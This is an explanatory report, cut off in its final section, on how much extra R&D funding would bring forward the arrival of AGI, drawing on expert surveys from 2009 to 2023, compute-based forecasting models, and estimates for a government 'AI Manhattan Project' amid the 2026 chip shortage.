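# How much added R&D funding would speed the arrival of AGI

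## The question, and what surveyed experts have answered since 2009

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually all cognitive work at least as well as people. Forecasts of when it will arrive usually assume some path for research and development (R&D) spending, often without stating it. Added funding is money beyond what companies and governments would have spent anyway, and its effect is the difference between AGI's arrival date on the expected spending path and its arrival date with the extra money. Only one of those paths will happen, so every estimate relies on either experts' judgement about the other path or a model of it.

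"More money" could mean that spending jumps once and then grows at its old rate, or that it grows faster every year from now on. As an invented example, suppose AGI requires twenty more doublings of some input, and the input doubles twice a year, so AGI is ten years off. A one-off doubling would save six months, while raising the pace to three doublings a year would save three years and four months. If AGI were only ten doublings away, the one-off doubling would still save six months, but the faster growth would save half as much as before. The effect also depends on whether the money goes to researchers' salaries or to the machines they work on, since the same grant will have very different results in a field short of ideas than in one short of machines.

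In these estimates, compute means computing work, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and training compute is the part used to train a model. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same compute produce a more capable model. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. A company that doubles its training compute and halves the compute its methods need has quadrupled its effective compute. Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by one percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the funding raises output by about 41%.

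### The AGI-09 survey

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, asked 21 people the funding question at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for researchers who aim specifically at human-level AI. Eleven were academics: six PhD students, four faculty members and a visiting scholar. Three led research at independent AI organisations and three at information technology organisations, while two were researchers at major corporations. The other two were an administrator at a non-profit and a software patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research, according to their magazine summary, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010).

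The respondents dated four milestones: passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for human, solving problems as well as a third-grade schoolchild, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing the human level. For each they gave a best estimate and a range, once on existing funding and once with a massive increase. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by a research group that studies AI forecasts, gives median dates for the Turing test of 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Massive funding changed the predictions by only a few years, a small reduction in a median wait of 31 years. This milestone is also easier than AGI as defined above, since the test in the survey seems to have meant ordinary social conversation.

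The funding question also contained a typo. Goertzel and colleagues describe the hypothetical as $100 billion a year for AGI R&D (a sum that AI spending has since passed), but AI Impacts reports that the question sometimes said $1 billion. The overall result therefore mixes answers about the two sums. If money helps at all, the smaller sum should have shifted estimates less, so the typo probably makes $100 billion look less useful than the respondents believed it to be. It probably doesn't overturn the finding, because their comments also support it.

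Many respondents thought that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated, capable researchers, and that massive funding would not produce these breakthroughs. "AGI requires more theoretical study than real investment," one wrote. Another argued that AGI would depend on successive generations of tools, each built using the one before, and that each generation would need time to mature even in a crash project. Several respondents went further and expected massive funding to slow the field down by turning scholars towards fundraising and administration. One thought it would increase corruption and the suppression of dissenting views in the long run.

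Several respondents also feared that funders would choose badly. They pointed to well-funded efforts that had followed a single paradigm and failed, such as Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a 1980s government programme built around logic programming. They preferred modest grants to a variety of groups over a "Manhattan Project" devoted to one approach. Baum and colleagues therefore report scepticism about massive funding "especially if it is concentrated in relatively few approaches", which is a narrower claim than that funding doesn't matter. In the published comments, respondents discuss only people, ideas and institutions. None of them mentions spending the money on computing power, which is the main way funding speeds up AGI in later models.

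Goertzel and colleagues argue that the scepticism was very likely sincere, because these respondents would gain most from increased funding. This makes lobbying an unlikely explanation, but it assumes that the respondents expected a share of the money. Their specialty occupied only a fraction of the AI field, and a giant programme committed to somebody else's approach could easily have left a PhD student or a small independent group worse off. Several of them recommended spreading modest sums widely instead, which would have suited them well. The respondents could also have been sincere but wrong. AI Impacts notes that people who attend such a conference are probably highly selected for optimism about timing, and someone who already expects AGI soon on existing budgets has fewer years for extra money to save.

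### What a small budget might have bought

One of the 21 respondents had doubts about $100 billion a year but faith in much smaller sums. In a blog post that reused the magazine article's title, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), this respondent called the $100 billion "a little rich" and took it as a way of asking how fast AGI would come if money were virtually no obstacle. The respondent thought a project led by the right people could develop AGI over ten years for well under $500 million, on top of what others would invest anyway in electronics, computer science and narrower AI. But a government would struggle to know who the right people were, so a well-designed public project would start many teams on $10–30 million each and shift money towards whichever produced the most promising results. The respondent expected this to take $2–4 billion over the decade and "almost certainly"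 succeed. The extra money, which makes the public budget at least four times the first, is roughly the cost of not knowing in advance which approach works.

Ben Goertzel, one of the survey's authors, gave a still smaller figure. In 2010, having just finished a two-volume book centered on an AGI design called CogPrime, he estimated the cost of a team to build it. The team would have 33 people, including about ten AI programmers, five infrastructure programmers, five roboticists and five people working on virtual worlds. At $130,000 each, they would cost $4.3 million a year, or about $5 million with hardware and an office, for a total of $25 million over five years. Doing the work outside the United States might reduce the total to $10–13 million. The result would be an "AGI toddler", a system that researchers could then teach and extend. Goertzel guessed that this would take five years, but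 thought three or even eight were possible.

At that price, the survey's $100 billion a year would have paid for 20,000 such teams, and even $1 billion a year would have paid for 200. If both Goertzel and the survey respondents were right, the returns to funding fell steeply. The first few million dollars a year would have brought AGI much closer, while the last few tens of billions would have made almost no difference. Elasticity would then vary with how much money a field already has.

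Goertzel's estimate deserves more suspicion than the survey answers, because Goertzel was openly looking for a backer. More importantly, the $25 million covers the cost of carrying out only one design. Goertzel conceded that the design still contained several unsolved research problems, each about the size of a PhD thesis, and that the whole approach might be mistaken, in which case the project would have produced a negative result. Goertzel also presented the team as the minimum for reasonably fast progress and thought that massively more funding would probably speed things up further. Most of the conference respondents doubted that it would help much.

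### Asking about the decade just past

Two years later, James Barrat and Goertzel surveyed 60 participants in the AGI-11 conference but did not repeat the funding question. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*, they asked only two questions, and the results cover when AGI would appear and whether it would benefit humankind.

In 2016, Katja Grace, John Salvatier and three collaborators asked machine-learning researchers about a past with less money instead of a future with more. The funding item in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) began, "Imagine that over the past decade, AI research had half as much funding". The cut covered both academic and industry labs, and the example was an average lab with $10 million a year instead of $20 million. The question was, "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?" Parallel items covered four other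 inputs, and each participant received three of the five at random. In the researcher item's scenario, there had been 500 researchers of the same quality instead of 1,000. In the hardware item's, the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 over ten years instead of the actual 20.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the questions almost unchanged and drew 738 responses, though not every participant saw every question.

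| Change imagined for the past decade | Median loss of progress, 2016 (answers) | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 30% (71) | 25% |
| Hardware cost down 5-fold, not 20-fold | 50% (64) | 60% |
| Half the effort on training datasets | 40% (71) | 50% |
| Half the funding | 40% (68) | 35% |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% (59) | 50% |

A third round in 2023 surveyed 2,778 researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that slower hardware gains again ranked as the most damaging change, with reduced researcher effort and algorithmic progress ranked lowest. They took the fairly even spread of answers as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of progress. The items aren't really comparable enough to support that conclusion. The hardware item leaves computing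 four times as expensive at the end of the decade, the funding item halves budgets throughout, and the algorithms item halves algorithmic progress, which is itself a product of researchers and funding. The 2016 medians add up to 210%, so they can't be shares of a single total.

Still, the funding medians suggest that money mattered a good deal. If the elasticity is constant, a 40% loss from halving the budget implies an elasticity of about 0.74 (because 0.5 to the power 0.74 is about 0.6), and the 2022 figure of 35% implies about 0.62. For researcher effort alone, the elasticities are about 0.51 and 0.42. A higher elasticity for funding makes sense, since funding pays for researchers' machines and data as well as the researchers themselves.

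If the elasticity of 0.62 held for budget increases, doubling the budget would make progress about 1.54 times as fast. The 2022 respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" within 37 years, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. At the faster pace, those 37 years would shrink to 24, so doubling the budget would bring the date forward by 13 years. The AGI-09 respondents expected a far larger increase to bring it forward by only a few years.

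The answers are too imprecise to support that calculation. "Progress" has no unit, and participants in the 2016 survey were told that the concept was imprecise and that they should answer about progress as they naturally conceived of it. If progress had been even over the decade, losing 40% of it would have left the field where it actually stood after six years, a delay of four years. But progress may not have been even. According to the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 67% of the 2016 respondents had seen faster progress in the second half of their time in their area than in the first. If progress had grown with the square of time, the field would have passed the 60% mark after about 7.7 years, and the same answer would mean a delay of 2.3 years. Neither estimate shows whether the delay would keep growing after the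 decade ended.

The answers also concern a cut to the AI field as it was when a lab with $20 million a year could serve as the example. Halving such a budget might slow progress more than doubling it would speed progress up, and doubling a budget thousands of times larger could have a different effect again. The remaining progress needed for AGI may also differ from the progress made so far. If the AGI-09 respondents were right that a piece of theory was missing, funding could have produced a lot of progress in the past decade and still have little effect on when AGI arrives.

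In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues suspected that some participants had misunderstood the items, because many more than expected answered 0% (no difference) or 100% (all progress lost). They also found that small changes in wording had large effects elsewhere in the survey. Participants who named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

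The 17-year difference from wording alone is much larger than the whole funding effect in the AGI-09 answers. The small 2009 survey was better designed in this respect, because each participant gave dates both with and without the extra money, so a personal tendency to guess early or late would largely cancel out when the two dates were compared. The later surveys asked for arrival dates and, separately, for opinions about past inputs, but not for a second date under a different budget. Forecasters who wanted both dates had to calculate them from explicit assumptions about what the money buys.

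## How compute-based forecasts turn spending into an arrival date

Between 2020 and early 2025, the most detailed AGI forecasts calculated the date from the compute that money could buy. They multiplied the dollars spent on the largest training run by FLOP per dollar to get training compute, then multiplied that by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. The forecast arrival date was when effective compute would reach the level needed to train AGI.

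All three quantities grow by some factor each year, so it's easiest to work in logarithms, where growth rates add. If E is today's effective compute, R is the required level and g is the yearly growth of ln E, AGI is ln(R/E)/g years away. If spending on the largest run jumps to k times its old level and then grows at its old rate, effective compute in every later year is k times what it would otherwise have been, and AGI arrives ln(k)/g years sooner.

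Suppose spending grows 3x a year, FLOP per dollar 1.33x and algorithmic efficiency 3x. Effective compute then grows 12x a year, so g is about 2.48. Doubling spending brings AGI forward by 0.69/2.48 years, or a little over three months, and a tenfold increase brings it forward by about 11 months. Each further doubling saves the same amount of time but costs twice as much as the one before.

Changing the growth rate of spending has a larger effect. Suppose AGI needs a million times today's effective compute. If effective compute grows 12x a year, AGI arrives in about 5.6 years. If spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still increase effective compute 4x a year, and AGI would take about 10 years. Saving those 4.4 years requires spending to grow about 450-fold, so a training run that cost $1 billion at the start would cost $450 billion at the end.

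Only spending on the largest training run counts in this formula, so doubling the budget of the third-place company changes nothing unless it overtakes the leader. The formula also holds algorithmic progress fixed. If the extra money speeds up that progress too, the gain is larger, by an amount that depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on compute.

### Cotra's spending path and its ceiling

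Cotra (2020) applied this calculation to "transformative AI" in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. AXRP's podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) defines this as AI that makes economic growth ten times as fast, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a transformative model by analogy with biology. In the hypotheses Cotra weighted most heavily, the model performs about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of thinking, ten times the central estimate for the human brain, and larger models need more training data. The median estimates under these hypotheses range from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Most of the spread comes from the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how long a model must work before anyone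 can tell whether a change has improved it. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

Cotra assumed that the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and that spending then doubles every two to two and a half years until it reaches 1% of US GDP, after which it grows only as fast as the economy. The ceiling is based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects, which suggest that a government could spend about 0.75% of GDP a year for four years. Cotra raised this to 1% for five years, because transformative AI would be worth more, and assumed that the final training run would take a fifth of the total, which gives the ceiling of 1% of a year's GDP.

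Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), which builds on this model, puts Cotra's growth rates at about 0.28 a year (in logarithms) for each of the three factors, or 0.84 in total. The total falls to 0.59 once spending reaches the ceiling. By the formula, if the milestone comes before spending reaches the ceiling, doubling spending brings the date forward by about 10 months and raising the ceiling has no effect. If the milestone comes later, spending can double only if the ceiling doubles to 2% of GDP, which brings the date forward by about 14 months.

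It was uncertain how soon spending would reach the ceiling. In a talk from about 2020, *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, Bergal noted that compute in the largest experiments had been growing 11.5x a year, mostly because of higher spending. The largest run of 2018 cost about $10 million. Spending alone could have sustained that pace only until 2022, when a single run would have cost close to $200 billion, about 1% of US GDP. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* extrapolated a slower trend of about 1.6x a year, which would take the largest run past $233 billion in 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062.

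### When nobody knows the required level

The time saved by a one-off rise in spending, ln(k)/g, depends on the size of the rise and on how fast effective compute is growing around the time AGI arrives. It doesn't depend directly on R, which nobody knows. Cotra's medians for R span seven orders of magnitude, which would take 19 years to cross at a growth rate of 0.84. This makes the arrival date very uncertain, but R changes the time saved only indirectly, for example by affecting whether AGI arrives before or after spending hits a ceiling.

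R matters much more when funding changes the growth rate, because faster growth saves less time over a smaller gap. If AGI needs a missing idea that no amount of compute can replace, as many of the AGI-09 respondents believed, more compute won't help until somebody has that idea.

Davidson's earlier report on "semi-informative priors" (2021) does not assume that AGI requires a particular level of compute. It treats AI research as a series of attempts, each with a small chance of producing AGI, and lowers its estimate of that chance as attempts fail. The effect of funding depends almost entirely on what counts as an attempt. If each calendar year is one attempt, money makes no difference. If each 1% rise in total researcher-years or in compute is an attempt, doubling that input adds about 70 attempts. With a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt, a figure chosen only for illustration, those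 70 attempts would give about a 7% chance of AGI. This approach suits someone who doubts that any biological analogy can show how much compute AGI requires, but it estimates how funding changes the probability of AGI and does not give a fixed number of months saved.

### Money that also pays for research

Davidson's 2023 model again uses a required level of compute. It estimates how long AI would take to go from readily performing 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to performing all of them. The second milestone is close to AGI as defined above. Davidson's best guess is that it requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, according to the abstract published by Open Philanthropy, the foundation behind the work. At Cotra's growth rates, that increase would take 11 to 15 years.

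Davidson expected growth in spending on the largest run to rise to about 0.97 a year, over three times Cotra's rate, once investors and governments "wake up" to AI that could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the economy. Growth would slow to about 0.22 when the largest run could no longer take a growing share of the world's chips. In the simulations, though, help from AI systems speeds up the work more than money does. In the medium scenario, the crossing takes 5 years with that help and 14 without it.

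The model also lets investment speed up research on chips and algorithms. From past data, Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research doubles FLOP per dollar 5.2 times. For AI software, he estimated about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, based on much weaker data. Cumulative spending responds slowly to a bigger annual budget because it includes all past spending. Annual chip research spending had been growing at about 5%. If it grew at 17% instead, FLOP per dollar would eventually double every nine months, but reaching that pace would take more than ten years.

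A one-off jump in spending would raise FLOP per dollar sooner. Suppose annual spending on chip research, about $70 billion when Davidson wrote, doubled overnight and then grew at 5% a year, as before. After five years, cumulative spending would be about 22% higher than without the jump. At Davidson's estimated returns, FLOP per dollar would then be about 2.8 times as high, before allowing for duplicated effort or the time needed to turn designs into chips. Davidson's model doesn't include such a jump, and he worried that this made it too conservative.

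Duplicated effort could cancel much of the gain. Researchers working in parallel often repeat each other's work, so the model raises each year's research input to a power below one. At the default of 0.7, doubling the input yields 62% more research. One reviewer lowered the exponent to 0.1, where doubling yields only 7% more, and found that full automation moved from 2040 to 2045. Another reader repeated the test and found a delay of two years with the model's aggressive settings and three years with their own settings. The reviewer then agreed that the five-year delay applied only to the "best guess" settings.

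The reviewer chose such a low number because the machine-learning study that the model's website cites for this parameter gives estimates from 0.02 to 0.13. But the test probably overstates the delay, because it changes only the exponent. If the exponent is lower, past budgets bought less effective research than Davidson assumed, so each unit of research must have achieved more to produce the progress that occurred. The penalty also applies to adding people who work in parallel, so a funder who pays for better tools for the same researchers might avoid much of it.

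Added funding may also attract more funding. Davidson noted that scaling up training runs early might cause the "wake up" and bring AGI forward by many years. The formula leaves out this effect because it assumes that spending returns to its old growth rate after the jump.

Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model calculates effective compute in the same way, but it derives investment from the returns that investors expect from automating work instead of taking it as an assumption. A subsidy in such a model can therefore change private spending too. If the subsidy makes AI look more profitable, private investors add money, and if it mainly bids up the price of chips, they may hold back. k is then the change in total spending after everyone has reacted, which could be larger or smaller than the subsidy.

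### Faster growth, earlier dates and smaller gains

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective from Astral Codex Ten, gives median dates of 2053 for Cotra's model and 2043 for Davidson's and considers both too late. Both models were close on spending and FLOP per dollar, but they greatly underestimated algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to grow about 30% a year and which actually tripled each year. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and had then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Cotra also reported spending less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's other three main components.

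Other forecasters did worse at predicting spending. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compared Cotra's assumptions with predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The tournament's median forecast was $35 million for the largest training run in 2024, with spending then doubling only every 8.4 years. In early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, according to an Epoch estimate quoted in the discussion of John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025).

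Crox put Epoch's newer data into Davidson's model, with effective compute growing about 12x a year instead of 2.5x. This change alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034, whereas the simple formula would have moved it to about 2029. The model probably gave a later date because it caps any single training run at 10% of the world's AI compute, and because Crox entered the new data cautiously. Crox also guessed that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the required compute from 10³⁶ to 2×10³² FLOP. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. Crox's three scenarios ran from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030. The earliest, with full automation by the end of 2026, was too optimistic.

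These shifts don't measure the effect of added funding, since much of the faster growth came from algorithms. In one test of spending alone, Crox raised the growth of semiconductor spending after "wake up" from 19% to 40% a year, which brought takeoff forward by only about four months. The effect is small because only about two years separate "wake up" from full automation in the central scenario, and after two years the faster growth leaves spending less than 40% higher than it would otherwise have been.

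The same correction that brought the dates closer also reduced what a one-off increase can achieve. Applying ln(k)/g to each set of growth rates gives:

| Growth assumptions | Yearly growth of effective compute | Gain from doubling spending | Gain from a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, after the spending ceiling | 1.8x | 14 months | 3.9 years |
| Cotra, before the ceiling | 2.3x | 10 months | 2.7 years |
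| Davidson's original settings | 2.5x | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| Crox, with Epoch's data | 12x | 3 months | 11 months |

An older paper, Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, anticipated this pattern. In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest machine-learning projects was doubling about every three months, and many people took this as a sign that very capable systems would come sooner. Garfinkel drew the opposite conclusion. If compute had been growing faster than people thought, each unit of compute had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would also be harder to sustain. In other fields, people usually see rapidly rising research spending as bad news.

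Garfinkel allowed for one exception. If evidence unrelated to recent trends, such as estimates of the brain's computing power, establishes how much compute AGI needs, faster growth in compute means reaching that level sooner, perhaps in five years instead of ten. Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts both depend on this kind of argument, which Garfinkel thought very difficult to make convincing.

Crox's second change is some evidence against Garfinkel's fear that extra compute would do little to improve AI systems. If Garfinkel had been right, the systems of 2024 would have been less capable than expected for their size, and the estimate of the required compute should have gone up. Crox instead lowered it by almost four orders of magnitude. However, that revision depends on the 2.5% figure, which Crox admitted was hard to ground in data, and on Davidson's guess about how much more compute full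 automation needs than the first 1%.

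## How far a crash programme could bring the date forward

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the government fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that such a project could manage a training run of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest run before July 2025. They assumed that the government would pool the private sector's AI chips and spend as large a share of GDP on compute as the Manhattan Project (0.4%) or the Apollo programme (0.8%) took at its peak, which came to about $122 billion or $244 billion a year.

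Berg and Ho estimated the size of the run in two ways. The first started from a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% spent on hardware and chips improving by 30% a year in FLOP per dollar. That would allow a 100-day run of about 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP. The second started from Nvidia's sales. If US purchases of AI chips stayed on trend and the project took most of them, it would have the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips, which could perform about 3×10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days.

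Berg and Ho put the power requirement at 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7, and thought a government could find it. Power companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to move the project to the front of the queue. But 7.4 gigawatts is probably too low. They seem to have assumed that a chip running at 40% of its rated speed draws only 40% of its rated power, but a chip waiting for data still draws a good deal. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At that ratio, 27 million H100-equivalents would need 30 gigawatts, or about 15 after two more years of the efficiency gains that Berg and Ho assumed. They chose a single site as the worst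 case, and spreading the run over several would make the power easier to find.

### Where the two years come from

Training compute for the largest models had been growing about 4x a year. At that pace, a 500-fold increase from mid-2025 would take until the end of 2029, so the project would be about two years ahead of trend, or a factor of 16 in compute.

Pooling accounts for about one of those years. Berg and Ho estimated that putting the country's chips under one organisation would multiply the compute of the largest project by four or five, even if the project used the same share of its chips for its biggest run as companies do. The remaining factor of three or four has to come mainly from increasing that share, by running a single job on almost every chip for 100 days.

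New money would add surprisingly little. Berg and Ho expected US companies to spend an average of about $230 billion a year on AI hardware without any project, which is roughly the same as the project's $244 billion budget. If the government's spending came on top of theirs, the stock of chips would grow to somewhat less than twice its size. That equals another five or six months of growth at 4x a year, if manufacturers could supply the chips.

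These advances are all in training compute, and Berg and Ho didn't give a date for AGI. If algorithms also keep improving, so that effective compute grows 12x a year, the formula for a one-off rise implies that a 16-fold increase would save about 13 months, and the doubling that new money might buy would save about three. If AGI would have arrived before the big run finished, the run saves no time.

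### Prices, trial runs and construction times

Berg and Ho acknowledged that the estimate leaves out how a huge new buyer would affect chip prices. Factories can't make many more chips within a few months, so much of any extra spending goes into higher prices. This happened in 2026 even without a government programme. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, although the chip was several years old. Memory prices rose too. If doubling a budget raised chip prices by 40%, it would buy only 43% more chips, and the time saved would fall from three months to less than two.

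When the supply of chips is fixed, extra money can only buy chips that would have gone to other buyers. That can still help one project do a larger training run, but it gives the field no more compute overall. Research also competes with paying customers for the same machines. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run AI models was growing 3.4x a year while demand grew roughly 10x, though its measures of demand were very uncertain.

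One of the tightest limits is production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC was still short of capacity on its most advanced production lines and in packaging, the step that joins processors to memory (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). Equipment for more packaging lines takes at least seven to nine months to arrive (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and customers were still asking for more (Scientific American, *What is the AI compute crunch*). A funder who wanted more compute in three years might do better to pay for factories than to bid for chips.

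Microsoft had money it couldn't spend on schedule. It cut its forecast for 2026 capital spending from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in the same week that demand still exceeded supply.

Some steps also have to happen in order. Before a company commits months of compute to a model of unprecedented size, it tests its methods in a series of smaller runs, because a setting that works at one scale can fail at the next. Berg and Ho suggested that this partly explains why GPT-4.5 took more time and much more human effort to train than expected. Their project would have had to raise training compute almost a thousandfold in two and a half years. More chips would let researchers run more trials at once, but a trial that depends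 on an earlier result would still have to wait for it. Few people can run such trials, and another large salary budget would partly move them between employers.

Construction imposes a longer wait. Lead time is the time between deciding to build computing capacity and being able to use it, and Epoch AI estimated how it rises with the size of a developer's investment:

| Investment in compute | What the developer needs | Lead time |
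|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. Epoch combined this with a guess that investors, unsure of the returns, pay for one expansion and wait to see what it earns before paying for a larger one. As lead times grow, each wait is longer than the last. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year, which would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the longer waits, Epoch put it at around 2035.

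The five-year delay is a rough figure. Elsewhere in the article, Epoch seems to take eight months per tenfold increase as its central estimate and calls four months plausible. The delay applies to a company's whole stock of compute, so training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share.

A government could shorten some of these waits without buying more chips. Much of the delay comes from investors' caution, so a guarantee to pay for several expansions in advance would let builders start each one before the last had earned anything. Builders can also apply for permits before the funding arrives. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the typical one to two years. But Epoch found little evidence on how much time extra money can save, and it expected lead times to slow growth regardless.

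### Private spending has passed the programme's budget

Companies now spend far more than the project would have. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies expected to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, and Fitzgerald thought a trillion dollars likely in 2027. At the third-quarter rate, the four companies spend the 2009 survey's $100 billion about every six weeks, and their expected spending for 2026 is about three times Berg and Ho's larger annual budget.

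The comparison with 2009 is a little unfair, because the survey asked about R&D on AGI, while capital spending also pays for warehouses and for computers that serve customers. Compute spending by the two leading specialist developers is a closer match. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending in the third quarter at an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Together, the two companies' spending almost equals the survey's sum, before allowing for inflation, though a large part of it still goes to serving customers.

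The project's 27 million chips have probably arrived early too. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total compute capacity had grown 2.6x over a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States. If both figures hold, the US total will be around 37 million by the end of 2026, a year before the project was due to reach 27 million, though some of those chips will not yet be installed.

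Heavy private spending makes a public budget of a given size less useful. Total AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, so another $244 billion spread across the industry would raise it by about a quarter. By the formula, that would bring AGI forward by only about one month, even if prices didn't rise. Giving the whole sum to OpenAI would multiply the company's compute budget almost sixfold, which by the same formula would bring AGI forward by nearly nine months. But while chips are scarce, most of the extra chips OpenAI bought would otherwise have gone to other developers.

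The benefit of pooling compute has shrunk less. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half. A project that took over all the compute in the United States would have had roughly five to seven times as much as OpenAI, which is a lead of a little over a year if compute grows 4x a year. That lead will shrink if the top companies keep growing faster than the industry. If one developer used 30% of the world's compute, pooling the American share would give the project only 2.4 times as much, a lead of seven to eight months. Many of the pooled chips would otherwise be serving customers, whose payments help finance the next generation of data centres.

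Public money would matter more if private money ran short, which is a real possibility. Fitzgerald found that the four companies' free cash flow (the cash their operations bring in, minus capital spending) had fallen 70% in a year, to $62 billion. A government that funded the work after investors pulled back would be preventing a slowdown, and the value of its spending would depend on how long that slowdown would have delayed AGI.

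### What the boom since 2012 shows about funding

Spending on AI has risen enormously since 2012, and so have the abilities of AI systems. Good results attracted money as well as depending on it, so the boom isn't a controlled test of the AGI-09 respondents' doubts about funding. Three researchers using two consumer graphics cards built AlexNet, the image classifier that drew the technology industry to neural networks in 2012. ChatGPT's success in 2022 set off a rush to build data centres, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled the following year. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April it signed contracts for several more gigawatts of computing capacity. Each of these successes also depended on earlier spending.

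The timing of recent progress doesn't settle whether added compute or new methods drove it. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter grew about 6x in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024. Yet scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have risen faster since late 2024, when companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. This suggests that the new method caused much of the speedup, but researchers may have needed the chips from the 2023 surge to make it work.

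The boom is evidence against the view of some respondents that massive funding would slow the field down. They had warned about concentration on one approach, and most of the money did go into neural networks, but progress continued. The boom is much weaker evidence of how far AI would have come with half or twice the money.

China offers a slightly better comparison, because US export controls, rather than disappointing results, have limited its supply of chips. About 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China, a seventh of the American share. Even so, in May 2026 Epoch AI described open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, as "not too far behind" in quality. If effective compute grows 12x a year, the formula predicts that a sevenfold gap would cause a lag of nine to ten months, which roughly fits that description.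 But Chinese developers can also learn from methods that American companies paid to discover, which would make their lag shorter than one caused by a worldwide funding shortage.

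## What slower funding would cost, and how AI researchers change the answer

A worldwide funding shortage would shrink training runs and also slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. A company's R&D compute consists of this experiment compute, training compute and the compute that runs AI systems as researchers. The ln(k)/g formula assumes that algorithms improve at the same pace whatever happens to spending. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead assumes that experiment compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress, and calculates how much delay a compute slowdown would then cause.

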